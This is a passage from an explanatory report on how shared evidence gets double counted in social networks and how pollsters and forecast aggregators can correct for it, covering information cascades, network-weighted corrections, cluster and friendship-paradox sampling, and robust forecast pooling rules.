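A language model that summarises public opinion could also change people's influence if everybody consults it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds such an aggregator to the averaging model. The aggregator takes in people's current beliefs and feeds a single output back to them. It helps if it brings the final consensus closer to the full pool of private evidence. Suppose everyone in the four-person network gives half their weight to an aggregator. If it averages all four beliefs equally, person 1's influence falls from 38% to 31% and person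 2's rises from 7% to 18%. If it draws only on person 1, person 1's influence rises to 73%.

A pollster who arrives after the voters have reached agreement hears the same number from everyone. That number carries as much information as 9 signals in the shopkeeper's town and 800 in the other, but the pollster can't tell from the answers which town it is. A margin of error calculated from the spread of the answers would be zero in both. If the pollster had come before anyone talked, averaging 1,000 answers would have used all 1,000 signals.

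### People who subtract what they have already heard

Someone who remembers every conversation and knows the whole network can do better than simply averaging what they hear. *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators* (Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz, 2010) studies people who each start with one equally accurate, normally distributed private signal. In every round, they tell their neighbours their best estimate, then update by Bayes's rule on what they have heard. They all end with the plain average of the private signals, whatever the shape of the network. With N people, this takes at most 2N × D rounds, where D is the number of links between the two people furthest apart.

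For example, five people in a row have signals that put the mayor's lead at 1, 2, 9, 3 and 3 points. After one exchange, the second person reports 4, the average of the first three signals, and the fourth person reports 5, the average of the last three. The person in the middle knows that each report averages three signals and that both include her own 9. She therefore multiplies each report by three, adds the results to get 27, subtracts the extra 9, and divides by five. This gives 3.6, the average of all five signals, whereas averaging the two reports would have given 4.5.

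After an exchange like this has finished, the pollster needs only one respondent, because any voter can report the town's combined evidence. Further respondents add no information, and a pollster who adds up their log odds reintroduces the double counting that the voters removed.

The pollster would learn much less about who knew what. Mossel and colleagues show that in a tree network, where only one path connects any two people, most people end up knowing hardly more about each other's private signals than they did at the start.

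These results require everyone to know the whole network. In *Learning in Local Networks*, Li and Tan (2016) make the more realistic assumption that each person knows only her own friends and which of them know each other. She behaves as if nobody else existed. She works out what each friend should already have heard, and treats any difference between that and the friend's report as new information. This works if the network is tree-like, apart from any groups in which everyone knows everyone.

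People count the same evidence more than once when the network contains a loop of four or more people who each know only their neighbours on either side, as Alice, Bob, Dan and Carol would if they all talked in both directions. A piece of news travels round the loop both ways, and the person on the far side mistakes the two arrivals for separate facts. The count rises with every lap until everyone is certain of whatever the original signal suggested. With several loops, the number of copies grows exponentially, and some people's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

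Even people who know the network may be unable to work out the hidden state if it changes over time. Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2023), in *Learning from Neighbours about a Changing State*, give an example with many media outlets that all learn last period's state from one source and each add fresh information of their own. Suppose the mayor's lead was 6 points last week and is 2 points this week, and every outlet puts 80% of its weight on its fresh information and 20% on last week's lead. The average report is 2.8 points, however many outlets a reader follows. The reader can't separate the new figure from the old one, because every outlet mixes them in the same proportions.

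The reader could solve her problem if the outlets differed in quality. Suppose half of them put only 40% of their weight on fresh information, so that their average report is 4.4. She can then take 1.5 times the first group's average and subtract half of the second's, which gives exactly 2, the current lead. The negative weight removes the old news, much as it removed a shared error with two unequal sources. Readers who assume that the outlets' errors are unrelated would give both groups positive weights, so they would never recover the current lead.

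Rumours are harder still, because people change them as they pass them on. In *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (2026), signals from many independent sources reach a learner along separate chains of people, each of whom may alter the message. No signal arrives twice, which is the best case for learning, but even slight uncertainty about how people alter messages can prevent learning. Suppose the original signals are 80% accurate and each person in a chain of twenty reverses the message 10% of the time. About 50.3% of the messages that arrive will say "ahead" if the mayor is ahead, and 49.7% if she is behind. If people were slightly more likely to turn "behind" into "ahead" than the reverse (10.2% against 10%), the share would rise by about half a point, nearly as much as the difference the learner is trying to detect.

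### Information cascades

In the cases so far, everyone has shared a probability or an estimate. If people reveal only a choice, such as which candidate they think is ahead, much of their evidence goes unshared.

Suppose that voters with 80% signals take turns publicly naming the candidate they think is leading, and that a voter whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with her own signal. The first two voters' choices then reveal their signals. If both name the mayor, the third voter has two signals for the mayor and at most one against, her own, so she names the mayor whatever her signal was. The fourth voter knows this and learns nothing from her choice, so he also names the mayor whatever his signal was, as does everyone after him. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) defines an information cascade as the point at which a person's action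 no longer depends on her private signal.

If the first two voters disagree, their signals cancel and the third voter is in the same position as the first. A cascade is certain to begin eventually, and here it takes about three voters on average. It settles on the wrong candidate about 6% of the time, whereas a majority of 1,000 independent judgements would practically never be wrong.

The pollster may find that 20 voters in a row named the mayor. If the pollster knows how the cascade formed, only the first two choices count as evidence, so the odds that the mayor is ahead are 16 to 1 and would be the same after 2,000 voters. If the pollster treats all 20 choices as independent evidence, the odds come to about a trillion to 1. *Learning to Unlearn* (2025) compares these two kinds of observer and finds that the rational one's log odds stop changing when the cascade starts, while the naive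 one's confidence can grow without limit.

No correction to these choices can recover the missing signals. In the path-counting model, every private signal changes somebody's belief, so a pollster who knows all the beliefs and the graph can recover every signal. In a cascade, a voter makes the same choice whichever signal she receives, so her choice is equally likely whichever candidate is ahead. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles point out that, for the same reason, no method of estimating the model's parameters becomes exact as the choices accumulate.

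Cascades of this kind depend on private signals being limited in strength. According to Dasaratha and He, Acemoglu and colleagues predict that rational people will eventually reach the truth if they can see recent choices and some of them may have arbitrarily strong private signals. For example, a voter who had seen the actual count would ignore the crowd, and later voters could learn from her choice.

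Whether early mistakes spread can also depend on how accurate ordinary signals are. *Robust Sequential Learning in Random Order Networks* (2026) describes a network in which signals are right with probability q. If q is below some threshold, three early voters will mislead everyone after them whenever all three are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − q)³. If q is above the threshold, other evidence still affects the later voters' choices, and in a large network the majority of those choices is correct.

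Voters in a cascade still have their private signals, and a pollster who can question them could ask for a probability instead of a name. After two choices for the mayor, a third voter would name the mayor whatever their own signal, but would put the chance at 98.5% if that signal agreed and at 80% if it disagreed.

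## Which samples allow the double counting to be removed

The pollster can remove the double counting exactly if voters report probabilities, the pollster knows who talked to whom, and the sample includes the right people. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles work out who those people are and how much weight to give each answer.

Their main example has eight people. Voter 1 tells voters 2 to 7 what she thinks, and those six report to the eighth person, a pollster who also has a private signal. The prior is even, and each signal is right 80% of the time. The mayor is ahead, and voters 2 to 7 have signals that favour the mayor, but voter 1 and the pollster have signals that favour the challenger. Everyone adds the log odds they hear to their own signal, as Dan did with Bob's and Carol's. One unit is again log 4, and positive numbers favour the mayor.

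| Person | Private signal | Total heard from others | Belief (units) | Belief (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | −1 | none | −1 | 20% |
| Voters 2 to 7, each | +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Pollster | −1 | 0 | −1 | 20% |

The pollster concludes that the mayor has only a 20% chance of being ahead, although six of the eight signals favour her. Voter 1's signal reached the pollster six times, once through each of the others, and cancelled all six of their signals.

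### Weights that count every signal once

The correction multiplies each voter's log odds by a weight that depends only on the network. Let T be a matrix with a row and a column for each of voters 1 to 7. It has a 1 in row i and column j if voter i's information reaches voter j, directly or through other people, and also along the diagonal, since everyone has their own information. Let t be a column with a 1 for every voter whose information reaches the pollster. The weights are

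w = T⁻¹t

These weights solve Tw = t, so for each voter's signal, the weights of all the people who have it add up to one. Babichenko and Garber's condition for experts with overlapping evidence has the same form. Nobody else learns the signals of voters 2 to 7 before the pollster does, so each of these voters gets a weight of +1. Voter 1's signal is in all seven beliefs, so all seven weights must add up to one. The other six add up to six, so hers is −5.

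If the pollster also polls voter 1, the corrected total is (−5 × −1) + (6 × 0) = 5 units. Adding the pollster's own signal reduces the total to 4, which corresponds to odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 0.9961. Pooling the eight private signals directly gives the same answer, since six favour the mayor and two don't.

The evidence for the mayor comes entirely from a voter who thinks the challenger is ahead. The other six heard her opinion and still ended up undecided, so their own signals must have favored the mayor.

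### Why the pollster can't do without voter 1

Without voter 1's answer, the pollster has the same problem as Dan, who couldn't tell which signals lay behind Bob's and Carol's reports of 50%. Either voter 1 was wrong and the other six were right, or the reverse. Both are possible whichever candidate is ahead, so the six reports have the same probability, about 5.2%, with either candidate in the lead, and the pollster learns nothing from them about who is winning.

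After the pollster's own signal is included, the mayor has a 20% chance, the same as naive pooling gave. So in this example naive pooling makes the best possible use of the six reports, and the problem is that the sample leaves out voter 1.

In general, Krishnamurthy and Hoiles prove that the pollster can calculate the corrected total from the beliefs collected if and only if the poll includes everyone with a non-zero weight. This condition applies to weighted sums that must be correct for every possible set of signals. A pollster who knows that every signal is worth exactly one unit can often calculate the total without polling voter 1. If even one of the six had agreed with her, that voter would have reported 94% or 6%, and the pollster could have inferred her signal from either figure. All six disagree with her only about 5% of the time, so Krishnamurthy and Hoiles are right to call their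 example extreme.

They offer a second method for a pollster who can't reach the missing people. The pollster lists every combination of signals that could have produced the collected beliefs, then adds up the probabilities of those combinations under each candidate. They apply it to someone who knows the network but sees only the eighth person's final belief of 20%. Eight combinations fit that belief. In seven of them, voter 1's signal favours the challenger and all but one of the other seven signals favour the mayor. In the remaining one, voter 1's signal favours the mayor and all the others favour the challenger.

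These combinations have a total probability of 0.0734 if the mayor is ahead and 0.0422 if she isn't, so the chance that she is ahead is 0.635. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles print 0.5544, which comes from leaving out two of the seven similar combinations.

### The smallest set of extra people

A pollster who has already recruited some voters can use the weights to decide who else to ask. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles calculate weights for each recruited voter in turn, and then for the pollster. The pollster then adds to the sample anyone who has a non-zero weight and whose belief the pollster doesn't already have, either directly or as part of someone else's answer. In the eight-person example, this adds only voter 1.

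When information passes through several layers of people, the order of the corrections matters. Suppose the pollster has recruited only Dan, who heard from Bob and Carol, who had both heard from Alice. The pollster's weights are 1 for Dan and zero for everyone else. These weights leave Dan's answer of 50% unchanged, but the right answer is 20%. They work only if Dan has already corrected his own belief, using weights of +1 for Bob, +1 for Carol and −1 for Alice. Dan's belief already includes Bob's and Carol's, so the pollster only has to ask Alice and subtract her log odds once from Dan's. That gives −1 unit, which is 20%.

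When everyone adds up what they hear, each person's private signal is their belief minus the beliefs they heard. The sum of all the signals therefore counts each belief once for the person who holds it and subtracts it once for each person who heard it directly. So the pollster can reach the same result more quickly by weighting each belief by one minus its number of direct listeners (not counting the pollster) and adding up the weighted beliefs. Alice's belief gets a weight of −1 and voter 1's gets −5. Bob and Carol have one listener each, so their beliefs get a weight of zero and the pollster can skip them.

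A pollster can skip few people when everyone hears everyone. If ten people speak in turn at a town meeting, the weights that remove the double counting run from −8 for the first speaker to zero for the ninth and +1 for the tenth, so the pollster needs everyone except the ninth speaker.

The weights can be calculated without seeing the answers. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles suggest that one administrator could hold the map of the network and another the answers, so that neither has both.

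### Errors in the map, the signals and the answers

The correction is only as accurate as the pollster's map of the network. Suppose 60 voters listened to a shopkeeper, but the map shows only 50 of them. The shopkeeper's weight should be −59, but the pollster will use −49, so the corrected total will count the shopkeeper's signal eleven times. If the signal is worth one unit, the ten extra copies multiply the odds by about a million in favour of the shopkeeper's preferred candidate. Mistakes about the people with the most listeners cause the largest errors, because a given percentage error in counting their listeners produces more extra copies.

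Krishnamurthy and Hoiles assume that the pollster knows the whole network, and suggest this might be true for Facebook. But Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *What Do Your Friends Think?*, point out that the companies running such networks don't publish the network structure, and that estimating it would cost too much for a poll.

Interviewing a random sample of voters doesn't produce a good map of friendships either. If the sample covers 20% of the town and the pollster records only friendships between sampled people, the map will contain about 4% of the town's friendships. Chan (2020) warns that simple random sampling gives biased estimates of network structure, such as the average number of friends, and prefers a procedure that starts with some people and follows their links outward.

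In a related problem, knowing the network can greatly reduce the number of people who must be sampled. *Learning Opinions in Social Networks* (Conitzer, Panigrahi and Zhang, 2020) studies how many people a company must question to work out who has heard a piece of news, assuming that anyone who has heard it passes it on to everyone they can reach. When the network is known, the number of interviews depends mainly on the size of the largest group in which nobody can reach anybody else. In a chain where each person tells the next, that group has only one member, however long the chain is.

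Suppose news starts somewhere in the middle of a chain of 1,000 people, so that everyone after that point has heard it and nobody before it has. If we know the order of the chain, 19 random interviews are enough to classify about 95% of the people correctly on average. But if we know only that the people form a chain, not their order, we can infer almost nothing about anyone we didn't interview. Conitzer and colleagues prove that determining with 90% confidence whether one particular person has heard the news then takes a sample proportional to the population. Their problem has no hidden state apart from the spread of the news, but a pollster who wants to subtract people's influence on each other depends in much the same way on knowing who is connected to whom.

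The voters need to know how accurate their signals are, but the pollster doesn't, because the voters' log odds already take the accuracy into account. If the voters overrate their signals, removing the double counting doesn't correct for this. For example, if the eight people think their signals are right 80% of the time and the true figure is 65%, the corrected answer is still 99.6%, when it should be 92%. The second method, which adds up combinations of signals, requires the pollster to know the accuracy too.

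Untruthful answers are a bigger problem when some of the weights are large. If voter 1 is embarrassed by her opinion and tells the pollster 50%, the corrected answer falls from 99.6% to 20%. Even rounding her answer from 20% to 30% lowers it to about 94%. The correction works only if voter 1 gives the pollster the same opinion she gave her friends, whether or not she believes it. If she told both the same lie, the subtraction still removes the extra copies, but one false report remains in the total. *Inference in Opinion Dynamics under Social Pressure* (2021) studies whether an observer can estimate people's fixed inherent opinions from the opinions they declare, which may differ because people want to conform.

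### Polling early and asking for private evidence

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to poll people before they talk to each other. All eight people in the example would then report their private signals, and adding the log odds would give 99.6% without any map. But early polling can't undo the effect of an article everyone has already read, and it misses evidence people acquire later. The pollster also has to know when the conversation will start, which is easier for a committee meeting than for an election.

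If people have already talked, the pollster can ask what they would think from their own evidence alone. The voters then do the subtraction instead of the pollster, and they know better than anyone what they heard and from whom. Even a partial correction helps. If voters 2 to 7 each removed only half of voter 1's influence, each would report half a unit in favour of the mayor. Adding the pollster's own signal would give 2 units, or 94%, far better than 20%. However, voters may not remember which of their reasons came from someone else. A voter who heard about the rally from three friends may think of it as something she simply knows.

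### Spreading the sample across clusters

A pollster who can't remove the influence of one voter on another can still avoid interviewing people who have influenced each other. Suppose the town has 100 separate circles like the one around voter 1, each with one speaker and six listeners. If the pollster interviews one listener from each circle, each answer combines that person's signal with the speaker's. No signal is counted twice, so the pollster can add up the log odds without correction. However, these 100 answers contain only 200 of the town's 700 signals.

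Survey statisticians measure the cost of interviewing people from the same cluster with the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced. If the pollster interviews b people in each cluster and the correlation within clusters is r, the design effect is

1 + (b − 1)r

Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective number of sources. This applies the formula for equally correlated sources within each cluster. The table shows the effective number for 1,000 interviews when the correlation within neighbourhoods is 0.05 and neighbourhoods are independent of each other. The margins of error are for a candidate with about half the vote.

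| Neighbourhoods | Interviews in each | Design effect | Effective number | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 | 5.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.45 | 690 | 3.7 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1.05 | 952 | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |

Cutting the number of interviews per neighbourhood from 50 to ten produces most of the gain. Cutting it further may not be worth the interviewers' travel costs.

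A newspaper that everyone reads still limits how much information the sample contains. If the newspaper creates a correlation of only 0.01 between voters in different neighbourhoods, 1,000 interviews in 1,000 neighbourhoods contain as much information as 91 independent ones.

Friends may not live near each other, so neighbourhoods aren't always the right clusters. *Partitioned Sampling of Public Opinions Based on Their Social Dynamics* (2015) uses people's interactions, possibly learned from social media, to estimate how similar each pair's opinions are likely to be. It groups people who are likely to agree, samples very few from each group, and combines the results. Ordinary stratified sampling groups people by traits such as age and gender, and needs estimates of how opinions vary within each group. The partitioned method needs the similarities between pairs instead. It can work with a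 rougher map of friendships than the subtraction method can, because a missing friendship only makes the groups somewhat less efficient.

### Asking voters about their friends

A pollster can ask voters about what they learned from their friends instead of trying to remove it. In an intent poll, people say how they will vote. In an expectation poll, they say who they think will win, so their answers may also draw on what they know about their friends' votes. A more precise question is what share of their friends will vote for the mayor.

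These polls estimate how many people hold an opinion. For the mayor's race, that is the hidden state, since whether she is leading depends on how people will vote. The polls would not help much with a question such as whether a bridge will open on time. Double counting also takes a different form in these polls, which count a popular voter many times because many respondents have that voter as a friend.

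In the simplest case, where friends are no more likely than strangers to vote alike, a respondent with *n* friends provides as much information as *n* voters. But according to Krishnamurthy's *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022), expectation polls are not always more accurate than intent polls, because some networks make expectation polls more biased.

In an extreme case, suppose nine customers support the mayor and each knows only a shopkeeper, who supports the challenger. The mayor has 90% of the vote. But when the pollster asks all ten what share of their friends support the mayor, the nine customers answer 0% and the shopkeeper answers 100%, for an average of 10%.

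Dasgupta, Kumar and Sivakumar addressed this bias in 2012 using a method called social sampling. According to *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014), they sample people with probability proportional to the reciprocal of their number of contacts, and weighting friends' answers by the same reciprocal corrects the bias from well-connected people. They tested the method and some variants on LiveJournal, a blogging network with more than five million members.

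The weighting removes the bias in the shopkeeper's town. Suppose the pollster samples everyone with equal probability, and each respondent adds up 1/d for every friend who supports the mayor, where d is that friend's number of contacts. A supporter with d contacts then appears in d people's answers with a weight of 1/d each time, and so counts exactly once. The customers answer 0 and the shopkeeper answers 9, so the average over the ten people is 0.9, which is the mayor's true share of support. If respondents still reported plain shares, sampling them in inverse proportion to their number of contacts would increase the bias, because it would select even more customers.

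An estimate that is right on average can still be very noisy. If the pollster asked only one person in this town, the estimate of the mayor's share would be 0% nine times in ten and 900% the tenth time. The estimate of the challenger's share would be 11% nine times in ten and 0% the tenth, which is much closer to the true 10%. Social sampling also requires respondents to know how their friends will vote and how many contacts each friend has, which Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy regard as its main limitation.

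### Choosing respondents by the friendship paradox

Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy's alternative is to ask only for the share of friends, but to ask people who have more friends. It relies on the friendship paradox, which the sociologist Scott Feld described in 1991. On average, people's friends have more friends than people in general do, because popular people appear on more lists of friends. Suppose half the voters in a town have 5 contacts and half have 15, so the average voter has 10. If you pick a random friendship and then pick one of the two people in it at random, that person has 12.5 contacts on average, because voters with 15 contacts are three times as likely to be picked.

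Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy propose two ways to reach such people without a map. A pollster who can follow links, as on a social media site, takes a long random walk from friend to friend and questions the person at the end. Otherwise, the pollster picks random voters and asks each for the estimate of one randomly chosen friend.

If votes are unrelated to friendships, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the average of 1/d over the people questioned, where d is a person's number of contacts. In the town where people have either 5 or 15 contacts, a randomly chosen respondent provides as much information as 7.5 voters, and a respondent at the end of a long random walk provides as much as 10.

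The disadvantage is that popular people's votes count for more. For the random walk, Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy prove that

bias = Cov(f, d) / E(d)

where f is 1 for a supporter of the mayor and 0 for anyone else, and d is the number of contacts. Suppose the mayor has the support of 60% of the well-connected half and 40% of the other half. Her true share is 50%, but the estimate will centre on 55%. Asking more people doesn't reduce this bias, so the method is best for small samples. If people otherwise make friends without regard to politics, it beats an intent poll in this town up to about 90 respondents. Beyond that, the pollster does better to ask random people how they will vote.

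Friends who vote alike reduce the advantage further. If the race is tied and each person has ten friends, eight of whom share that person's preference, a respondent is worth about 2.8 voters instead of ten. In a town divided into two camps with no friendships between them, a respondent is worth one voter. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy's general bound on the variance behaves similarly, because it is proportional to the square of a number that measures bottlenecks in the network and approaches one as the town comes closer to splitting in two.

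Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested the methods on five real networks of about 4,000 to 14,000 members each: Facebook friendships, co-authors of physics papers, and the Facebook pages of athletes, politicians and companies. They simulated 600 polls at each sample size, up to about 1% of the network. The methods based on the friendship paradox were more accurate than either an intent poll or the same question put to random members. However, they used artificial votes, which they assigned at random and then swapped in some cases to make popularity slightly correlated with voting. Friends therefore had little tendency to agree, and every respondent knew their friends' votes exactly. Real elections would be harder to poll, because friends agree more often and know less about each other's votes.

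A pollster who reaches people through their friends can also ask about their own votes, then correct for popularity. Respondent-driven sampling does this for hard-to-find groups, such as people who inject drugs. A few initial participants recruit people they know, who recruit others, and each answer gets a weight inversely proportional to the respondent's number of contacts. Respondents only have to count their own contacts. In the town where the random walk gave 55%, these weights bring the estimate back to 50%. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* reports that more than 120 such studies have been done worldwide, and that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention chose the method for a study of drug users in 25 cities.

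The friendship paradox could also help a pollster find the people whose opinions have to be subtracted. A pollster who picks one of voters 1 to 7 at random has a one in seven chance of getting voter 1. If the pollster then asks that person to name a friend from the group, the chance that the friend is voter 1 is six in seven. *Effectiveness of Alter Sampling in Social Networks* (2018) considers the same method for a village with only enough vaccine for a few people and no map of who knows whom. But a well-connected person may listen more than they talk, and the pollster still has to find out how many people that person influenced.

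### Choosing between the designs

| Design | What the pollster must know | What respondents must be able to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll the common source and subtract | Who heard from whom | Give honest probabilities | Multiplies errors in the map and the answers |
| Poll before people talk | When they will start | Report their own view | Misses later evidence |
| Ask for views based on private evidence | Nothing about the network | Separate what they saw from what they heard | Memory |
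| Spread interviews across clusters | Roughly who belongs together | Answer any ordinary question | Influences that reach every cluster |
| Social sampling | How to draw a random sample | Know friends' votes and numbers of contacts | Can be very noisy |
| Ask friends of random people | How to reach them | Know friends' votes | Bias towards popular people's votes |
| Respondent-driven sampling | How to find the first participants | Recruit others and count their own contacts | Recruits may resemble their recruiters |

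A pollster without a map of who influenced whom cannot subtract the double counting exactly, but can still use all the other designs in some form. If the voters misjudge how accurate their evidence is, designs that count votes are safer than those that add log odds, because each vote counts as one whatever the reason for it.

Dishonesty is harder to design around. Krishnamurthy argues that asking people about their friends makes it easier to be honest, since a respondent can reveal an unpopular opinion without admitting to holding it. That helps only if people are more open with their friends than with pollsters. If they hide their votes from everyone, their friends will pass on the same false answers.

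Even a good map of the network may not be worth collecting. In *Can we infer the preference of a networked population* (2019), Dhamal, Vallam and Narahari used a Facebook app to study how preferences are spread across a network, and designed algorithms to choose the most representative people. The algorithms worked very well for personal topics such as lifestyle, but for social topics such as government policy, a simple random poll of reasonable size was enough.

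## Pooling rules when the overlap is estimated or unknown

A pollster who doesn't know who influenced whom must still combine the answers into one estimate. Adding the log odds makes the estimate too confident if the sources share evidence, and averaging the log odds makes it too cautious if they don't.

The correction is simple if all the sources share one body of evidence and everything else they know is private. Write C for the log odds that the shared evidence supports on its own, including the prior. Each report is C plus a private part, so the sum of n reports contains C n times. It belongs there once:

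L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)C

If the sources share nothing but the prior, this is the same as the earlier correction for the prior.

Suppose four voters have read the article about the half-empty rally, which on its own makes the odds 2 to 1 against the mayor. Each voter also has private evidence that doubles the odds in her favour, so all four report 50%. Adding and averaging both give 50%. The correct odds are ½ × 2⁴, or 8 to 1 in her favour, which is 89%.

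The pollster has to estimate C, and the formula multiplies any error by n − 1. If the pollster thinks the article made the odds 3 to 1 against the mayor, the answer rises to 96%. If the estimate is 1.5 to 1, the answer falls to 77%. With 20 voters instead of four, the mistaken estimate of 3 to 1 would multiply the final odds by more than 2,000.

### The partial information model

Often each pair of sources shares different information, so there is no single part common to all of them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) models this case. It treats the evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, some for an event and some against it, and the event happens if the whole pool adds up to a positive number. Each forecaster sees the total of some part of the pool and reports the correct probability given that total. Forecasters disagree only because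 they have used different evidence.

The pool's total is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1, so the prior is even. A forecaster who has used a fraction δ of the pool knows a total X, which has variance δ. The rest of the pool has variance 1 − δ, so the forecaster reports

p = Φ(X / √(1 − δ))

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. Applying the inverse of Φ to a probability gives its probit, which behaves much like log odds.

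Suppose N forecasters have each used a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The best estimate from their reports is the average probit multiplied by

m√(1 − δ) / √(1 − mδ), where m = N / [1 + (N − 1)λ]

The expression for m is the formula for the effective number of sources, with λ in place of the correlation between errors. Multiplying by a factor above one is a form of extremizing, or moving an averaged probability further from the starting probability. The table applies the formula to five forecasters who have each used a tenth of the pool and whose forecasts average 60% on the probit scale.

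| Evidence any two forecasters share | Effective number | Extremizing factor | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6.7 | 95.5% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 2.7 | 75.6% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 67.0% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 60.9% |
| All | 1 | 1 | 60.0% |

The factor also depends on how much of the pool the group has seen. If each forecaster had used 30% of the pool and shared half of that 30% with any other forecaster, the group would have seen more of the pool, so the factor would be 2.0 instead of 1.7.

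Satopää and colleagues also compare the average probit with the forecast of someone who has all the forecasters' evidence. They prove that when the forecasters' evidence differs, this ideal forecast is more likely than not to be the more extreme of the two. But it can be less extreme. Suppose an article makes the odds 4 to 1 for the mayor, and two readers each have private evidence that halves those odds. Both report 2 to 1, or 67%, but their combined evidence supports only even odds, so extremizing would move the pollster further from the right answer.

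### A test on real forecasts

Forecasters were extremizing averages before this model existed, simply because it improved their scores. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Each year the project named its most accurate 1% "super-forecasters". The test used forecasts by 44 of them on 123 world events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by a certain date. Between 17 and 34 people forecast each event.

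Satopää and colleagues had to estimate the model's δ and λ from the forecasts of a single event, with no past record, so they chose the values that made the observed forecasts most likely. This is possible because well-informed forecasters tend to give forecasts further from 50%, and forecasters with the same evidence tend to agree.

They scored each method by its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better.

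| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always forecast the share of events that happened | 0.152 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.132 |
| Average the log odds | 0.128 |
| Average the probits | 0.128 |
| Partial information model | 0.123 |

The model improved on the constant forecast by 0.029, about a fifth more than the better averages did. It was also better calibrated than they were and better at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

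This evidence is encouraging but modest. Satopää and colleagues compared the model only with plain averages. They left out extremizing rules fitted to past questions, since these need known outcomes, so the test can't show whether estimating the overlap beats choosing a good constant. The model also assumes an even prior, but only 23 of the 123 events (19%) happened. Extremizing from that base rate would raise an average forecast of 30%, whereas the model lowers it. Some of the model's gain may therefore have come from pushing low forecasts lower on questions where most answers were no.

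Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a team of super-forecasters often needs little or no extremizing. They explain that the team members know a great deal and work together, so each forecast already contains most of what the team knows. In the model, if five forecasters each use 60% of the pool of information and any two share 90% of what they use, the extremizing factor is only 1.17, which moves an average forecast of 60% to 62%.

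Forecasts from people who rated their own expertise more highly also seemed to need less extremizing. But in the model, forecasts need more extremizing when forecasters know more and the overlap is fixed, so the experts must also have had more evidence in common.

### Worst-case error with two experts

A pollster who can't estimate the overlap may want a rule that works tolerably well whatever it is. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, judge rules by their regret relative to an ideal observer, whom they call the omniscient expert. They assume that the real experts share a prior, update by Bayes's rule and report honestly. If f is the pooling rule, x₁ to xₙ are the reports and x̂ is the omniscient expert's forecast, then

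regret = max E[(f(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̂)²]

where the maximum is over every set-up the pollster considers possible. A regret of 0.25 corresponds to a typical miss of 50 percentage points, and 0.0225 to one of 15.

No rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25 when the set-up is unrestricted. Suppose the mayor will lead if exactly one of two minor candidates withdraws. Each candidate is equally likely to stay or withdraw, and each expert knows the plans of a different candidate. Both experts always report 50%, although together they know whether the mayor will lead.

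Arieli and colleagues then suppose that one expert knows everything the other knows and possibly more, but the pollster doesn't know which expert that is. Averaging the probabilities has a regret of 0.0625. The worst case is when one expert knows nothing and the other knows the answer, so the average is 25 points from the truth. Always trusting the more extreme forecast is worse, with a regret of at least 0.071, because the better-informed expert may have learned something that brought a confident forecast back towards 50%.

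The best rule is a weighted average of the two forecasts, with a regret of about 0.0225. It weights each forecast x by 1/[x(1 − x)], or by the square root of that if the forecasts are more than 40 points apart. For example, it combines forecasts of 55% and 90% into 81%, while a plain average gives 72.5%.

The following example shows why no rule can do better. The less-informed expert reports either 19% or 81%, and the other expert's extra evidence either makes the answer certain or switches the forecast to the opposite figure. About 24% of the time, the pollster sees one report of 19% and one of 81% and can't tell which came from the better-informed expert. The safest answer is then 50%, which is 31 points from the better forecast.

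The same limit of 0.0225 applies when the experts' signals are independent given the state, but here the difficulty is that the prior is unknown. Suppose both experts report 50%. If the prior was 19%, both received good news about the mayor, and the correct pooled probability is 81%. If the prior was 81%, both received bad news, and the correct pooled probability is 19%. Arieli and colleagues propose using the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior, which guarantees a regret of at most 0.026. Adjusting the guess lowers this to 0.025.

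Later work has almost closed the gap. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) treats the problem as a game in which nature picks the set-up and the aggregator picks the rule, and gives an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules when the list of set-ups is finite. Chen and colleagues found an explicit log-odds rule with regret just below 0.0226.

### Larger crowds and unknown priors

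Asking more people doesn't solve the problem of the unknown prior. Suppose three quarters of a very large crowd report 75% and the rest report 25%. Arieli and colleagues show that this pattern can arise in two ways. If the prior was 50%, the mayor is almost certainly ahead. If the prior was 70%, she is almost certainly behind, because people would have been more optimistic if she were ahead.

By chaining many such cases, they prove that even with independent and equally informed experts, the lowest regret any rule can guarantee approaches 0.25 as the crowd grows. Their bound is 0.25 − 3√(log n / n), which is below zero for crowds of up to about 1,000 people (excluding tiny ones) and is 0.16 for 10,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a good rule for a panel of ten. A pollster who knows the prior can avoid the problem entirely by adding the experts' log odds and correcting for the prior.

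Chen and colleagues assume the pollster knows even less. In their set-up, complete evidence would show only which of two probabilities applies, such as a 40% or a 70% chance of rain, whereas in the standard set-up it would show whether the event happens. The pollster also doesn't know what the two probabilities are. They also ask how much it would help to know how often each expert gives each forecast.

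| What the pollster can assume about two experts | Lowest regret from the reports alone | Lowest regret if each expert's usual spread of forecasts is also known |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0.25 |
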